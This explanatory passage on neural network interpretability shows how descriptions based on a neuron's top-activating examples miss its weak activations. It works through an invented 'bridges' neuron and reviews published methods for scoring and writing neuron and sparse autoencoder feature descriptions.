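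Researchers also disagree about what it means for a unit to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, distinguishes five criteria in current use: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature reliably detects the bridge when its activation is high, but the full set of texts that activate it is far from coherent.

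## What top examples leave out and how to describe the whole range

If a neuron's top examples all mention bridges, we can conclude that when the neuron fires strongly, the text probably mentions a bridge. We can't conclude that the text mentions a bridge whenever the neuron fires, or that the neuron fires whenever a text mentions one. A one-word label such as "bridges" could be read as any of these three claims.

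### Precision and recall

A description's recall is the share of the neuron's activating inputs that fit it, and its precision is the share of inputs fitting it that activate the neuron. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a learned feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because "stop" appears in many other contexts. The description "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

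Suppose we run a million passages through a language model, and 1,000 of them mention a bridge. An invented neuron responds as follows.

| Activation (share of maximum) | Typical activation | Passages | Passages that mention a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 70% | 100 | 95 |
| 20% to 50% | 30% | 900 | 450 |
| Above 0%, up to 20% | 5% | 9,000 | 355 |
| Zero | 0% | 990,000 | 100 |

How good the label "bridges" is depends on which activations we count.

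| Activations counted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Above 20% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| All above zero | 9% | 90% |

Someone who checks the label against the top examples sees only the 95%. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies with human raters work this way, and says that this method measures only recall.

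We can't tell from the 9% what the weak activations are. The 8,645 weakly activating passages without a bridge could be about piers and tunnels, could be about recipes, or could have no topic in common.

### How scores change with the test inputs

In OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2, GPT-4 described each neuron using the texts that activated it most. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and used the top 20 for each neuron because these led to better descriptions than random texts did. Each description's score was usually the correlation between the activations GPT-4 predicted from it and the actual ones.

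OpenAI calculated this score in two ways. The "random-only" score used randomly chosen texts, while the "top-and-random" score also included texts that activated the neuron strongly. OpenAI added these partly because neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain almost no activations. Another reason was that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that fits all its activations, and OpenAI wanted to know how well the method would work if researchers solved that problem.

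Even the more generous score was low, averaging 0.147 in the only layer for which Atkinson and Feucht give an average. Oikarinen and Weng report that, under random-only scoring, most of OpenAI's descriptions scored close to zero when judged by ablation. This method replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* ran the same check on learned features. GPT-4 described each feature from five strongly activating texts, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activations on five more strongly activating texts and five random ones. The predictions scored considerably lower on random texts alone. The learned features still scored higher than the model's own units and the other alternatives, especially in early layers. So for learned features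 too, descriptions based on top examples fit the whole range of activations less well.

Both kinds of score can mislead for the invented neuron. Over all million passages, the correlation between its activation and the presence of a bridge is 0.56. In a sample that is half strongly activating passages and half random ones, the correlation rises to about 0.95, because almost every passage either mentions a bridge and activates the neuron strongly or does neither. A random sample of 100 passages has only a 10% chance of including one that mentions a bridge. Without one, the activations predicted from the description are all zero, so the score can't be positive. This is why the paper on sparse autoencoders warns that small random samples underestimate the true correlation.

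Even the correlation over all the passages mostly reflects strong activations. Weak activations make up 90% of this neuron's firings but only 15% of its total squared activation, so a description can be wrong about nearly all the weak ones and still score 0.56.

### Different meanings in different datasets

OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do badly on texts unlike those used to test them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a case of this in BERT, an early Google language model. In questions from the website Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they showed people taking out things such as documents and business cards.

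The researchers then labelled sets of ten sentences, two people to a set, without knowing whether these were top examples or a random selection. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Random directions in the model's hidden state gave almost the same result, with patterns in 82% of sets. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore not evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network.

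Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the top ten come from a different group of similar sentences in each. Unusual sentences also recur across neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top examples for 56 of the 768 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual sentences.

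Some of these conflicting meanings could come from different activation bands. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top example from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top example from the other. But different bands can't explain the conflicts where the ranges overlapped. As in NeuronLens, these "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state, so the result may not fully apply to neurons with a ReLU.

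To look beyond the top examples, the researchers also divided each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single dataset, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only about 2% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. By chance, we would expect 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four. BERT therefore has some directions with a consistent meaning, but finding them requires more than one dataset.

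### Sampling from every tenth of the range

One remedy is to write the description from examples of every strength. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, did this for learned features in several steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Rank the feature's activations and divide them into deciles.
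3. Show a language model 40 short passages drawn from all the deciles, with the activating words marked, and ask it for a description.
4. Test the description on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 passages that don't activate the feature.

The table shows median scores for over 500 features in Gemma 2 9B, on tests with marked words (fuzzing) and whole passages (detection).

| Source of the description | Fuzzing | Detection |
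|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Every decile | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| A different feature's description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The improvement is small, and descriptions based on top examples did slightly better on a third test, which measures the similarity between descriptions and passages. They were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but missed more of the weakly activating ones. All the descriptions did worse in the lowest deciles.

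Two of the features show that either choice of examples can give the better description. The language model described one feature, based on its top examples, as representing buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When it was given examples of every strength, it added words such as "buff" and "Buffy" to the description, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to respond partly to spelling, so its weak activations were a sign that the first description was wrong.

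The second feature responds to food. The language model's description based on the top examples scored 0.89 on detection. When given examples from every decile, it produced a vague description about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54. The test passages came from all ten deciles, so the 0.89 is evidence that most of the feature's weak activations are also related to food. The language model did not identify this pattern in the mixed examples.

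Deciles can hide a pattern in this way because each contains the same number of activations, not an equal part of the range. In the invented neuron, the nine lowest deciles lie below 20% of the maximum. A sample of 40 passages would include about four bridges and four from the top decile, and two times out of three it would contain no strong activation. It would be better to divide the range into bands of equal width, as the Circuits team did for the curve detector, and describe each band separately.

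Ordinary neurons scored much lower than learned features. Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons for each token as active. In Gemma, the median fuzzing score was 0.62 with the top 32 neurons and 0.59 with the top 256. Including weaker activations therefore made neurons slightly harder to describe, but neurons weren't easy to describe even without them.

Some newer methods still concentrate on strong activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's different meanings, but starts from texts that activate it strongly. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe learned features. Another model writes texts that fit each description, and the training favours descriptions whose texts produce the highest activation. For one feature, a description mentioning the programming language Dart led to a text with an activation of 135.5, above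 the listed maximum of 80.6. This is good evidence that the description names something the feature responds to. But because only the highest activation counts, a description that left out half of what activates the feature could do just as well.

### Linear explanations

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to predict a neuron's activation with a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

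Here P is the probability that a concept is present in the picture. They find the concepts and weights as follows:

1. Use SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to estimate how likely each of about 8,400 concepts is to be present in each picture.
2. Fit a weighted sum to the neuron's activations on 70% of the pictures, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. From the concepts with the largest weights, choose the one that predicts the activations best.
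4. Keep adding concepts, up to ten, as long as each raises the correlation on a separate set of pictures by more than 0.02.
5. Recalculate the weights for the chosen concepts and test the result on the remaining pictures.

The fit uses every picture, so a concept that activates the neuron weakly can appear with a small weight. The table compares methods on layer 4 of ResNet-50, using results from both of the research group's papers.

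| Method | Concepts per neuron | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 15 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | More than 1 | 0.23 |
| Linear explanation | 1 | 0.24 |
| Linear explanation | 4.7 on average | 0.38 |

Oikarinen and Weng's method scores 0.38, twice as high as CLIP-Dissect. The best earlier method in the comparison, INVERT, combines class labels with logical operators such as OR and scores 0.23. When limited to one concept, Oikarinen and Weng's method keeps roughly a quarter of its gain over CLIP-Dissect, and the rest comes with longer descriptions. Length doesn't guarantee a high score, since La Rosa and colleagues' method uses 15 concepts and scores lower than CLIP-Dissect, which uses one. But the comparison disadvantages their method, because its labelled pictures lack many of the animal species needed to describe ImageNet neurons.

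A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The ablation score is lower. It compares the harm from replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones to the harm from replacing them with their average:

ablation score = 1 − (change in loss with predictions ÷ change in loss with the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for every picture scores 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07, so their predictions avoid only 7% of the change in loss. The best of the three earlier methods that Oikarinen and Weng tested this way scored 0.02.

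Part of the higher correlation may also come from using related models to write and test the descriptions. When Oikarinen and Weng tested them with a model from another family, the correlation fell to 0.30 for linear explanations and 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. They suggest that low scores in general could come from poor descriptions, a poor testing model, or neurons that have no simple description, and they think the last accounts for much of the problem. That would fit the interference view, but scores could also be low because the list of concepts used in the descriptions is incomplete.

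Longer descriptions are also harder to understand. CLIP-Dissect describes one randomly selected neuron as "madagascar". The neuron's linear explanation gives the largest weights to cups, lemurs and Newfoundland dogs, followed by spitz dogs, angoras and mammals. This list is more complete, but it is hard to tell from it what the neuron detects.

A linear explanation can also omit a reliable response in a weak band. Suppose the data contain 1,000 recipes, each of which activates the invented neuron at 5% of its maximum, while only 100 passages activate it strongly. Adding "recipe" to "bridge" still raises the correlation by only about 0.014, below the 0.02 needed to include it.

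When a concept appears with a small weight, we can't tell from the weight which view is correct, just as we couldn't tell from the chart for neuron 136 why the neuron responds to dogs.

Oikarinen and colleagues later tested one-concept descriptions with human raters. Raters make mistakes on about 13% of pictures, so for a rare concept, false reports would far outnumber correct ones, as with the hand labels for curves. They therefore combined the ratings with a computer model's estimates of whether the concept was present. They also chose 90 pictures per neuron, favouring those where both the activation and that estimate were far from average, and weighted the ratings to correct for this selection.

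Linear explanations again did best, with an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for three other methods. The researchers think this is because the other methods focus on the highest activations. But many weak activations are close to a neuron's average, so the raters probably saw few of them. The result is therefore better evidence for fitting a description to the whole range than for any particular claim about weak activations.

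### Diagnosing a weak band

Researchers need to study a weak band separately to find out what it contains. Made-up results for the band below 20% of the invented neuron's maximum can serve as an example.

Researchers can select 200 passages at random from the band and 200 that don't activate the neuron. A class that makes up 5% of the band should then appear about ten times. Repeating this with a second dataset is worthwhile, given what happened with BERT.

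**Label the passages blind.** Use a separate sample to decide on the labels, since people can find chance patterns in almost any set. Then mix the 400 passages and have two people label them without knowing which ones activate the neuron. Suppose they agree on these results:

| Label | Weak band | Silent passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 8 | 0 |
| Pier, tunnel or ferry | 30 | 2 |
| Recipe | 22 | 0 |
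| None of these | 140 | 198 |

A researcher can repeat the process with a neuron from an untrained network, which has random weights, using a band that contains the same share of passages. If recipes are just as common in that band, training probably didn't create the pattern.

One way to describe weak activations is to find their causes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* turned off each learned feature in the previous layer and measured how far the activation under study fell. It used texts that produced at least half the maximum activation, but the same method could work for a weak band. Suppose piers and tunnels activate the neuron through the same earlier features as bridges, recipes activate it through a cooking feature, and the 140 other passages activate it through many small contributions that differ from passage to passage.

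To test whether the network uses a neuron's weak response to recipes, researchers can replace each weak activation in the recipe passages with one from an unrelated passage, leaving strong activations alone. They can then check whether the model predicts the next words less well, and compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size. One neuron's effect may be tiny, so the test could take all 1,000 recipes. If the predictions get worse, the network probably uses the response. If they stay the same or improve, the response is more likely to be consistent interference.

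The three views predict different results:

| Test | Partial match | Second function | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind labels | Things similar to the main feature | An unrelated class that is rare among silent passages | Usually no common class |
| Untrained network | Pattern absent | Pattern absent | No clear prediction |
| Causes | The same as for strong activations | A separate cause that recurs | Many small causes, or overlap with a related feature |
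| Ablating the band | May harm predictions about similar things | Harms predictions about that class | Little average effect, or an improvement |

All three can be true of the same band. In this one, bridges and similar things make up 19% of the sample and recipes 11%. The other 70% looks like interference, but it could contain small classes. A class that made up 1% of the band would include 90 passages, almost as many as activate the neuron strongly, but would appear only about twice in the sample.

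### Writing a description that states its range

A useful description gives the activation levels it covers and how often it is right at each level. It should also name the dataset and its size, because the maximum depends on both. If ablation had confirmed that the network uses the response to recipes, the description of the invented neuron could read:

> The neuron was tested on one million web passages. When it fires above 50% of its maximum (1% of firings), 95% of the passages mention a bridge. Between 20% and 50% (9% of firings), half do. Below 20% (90% of firings), about 4% mention a bridge, 15% mention a pier, tunnel or ferry, and 11% are recipes. The rest of the passages in this lowest range have no known pattern. The neuron fires for 90% of passages that mention a bridge. The model uses the neuron's weak response to recipes.

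This description is much longer than "bridges", but it shows how far people can rely on the neuron. Suppose someone used the neuron to search for passages about bridges. With a threshold of 50% of the maximum activation, 95% of the results would be correct, but the search would find fewer than a tenth of those passages. With a threshold of 20%, it would find just over half of them, and just over half of the results would be correct.
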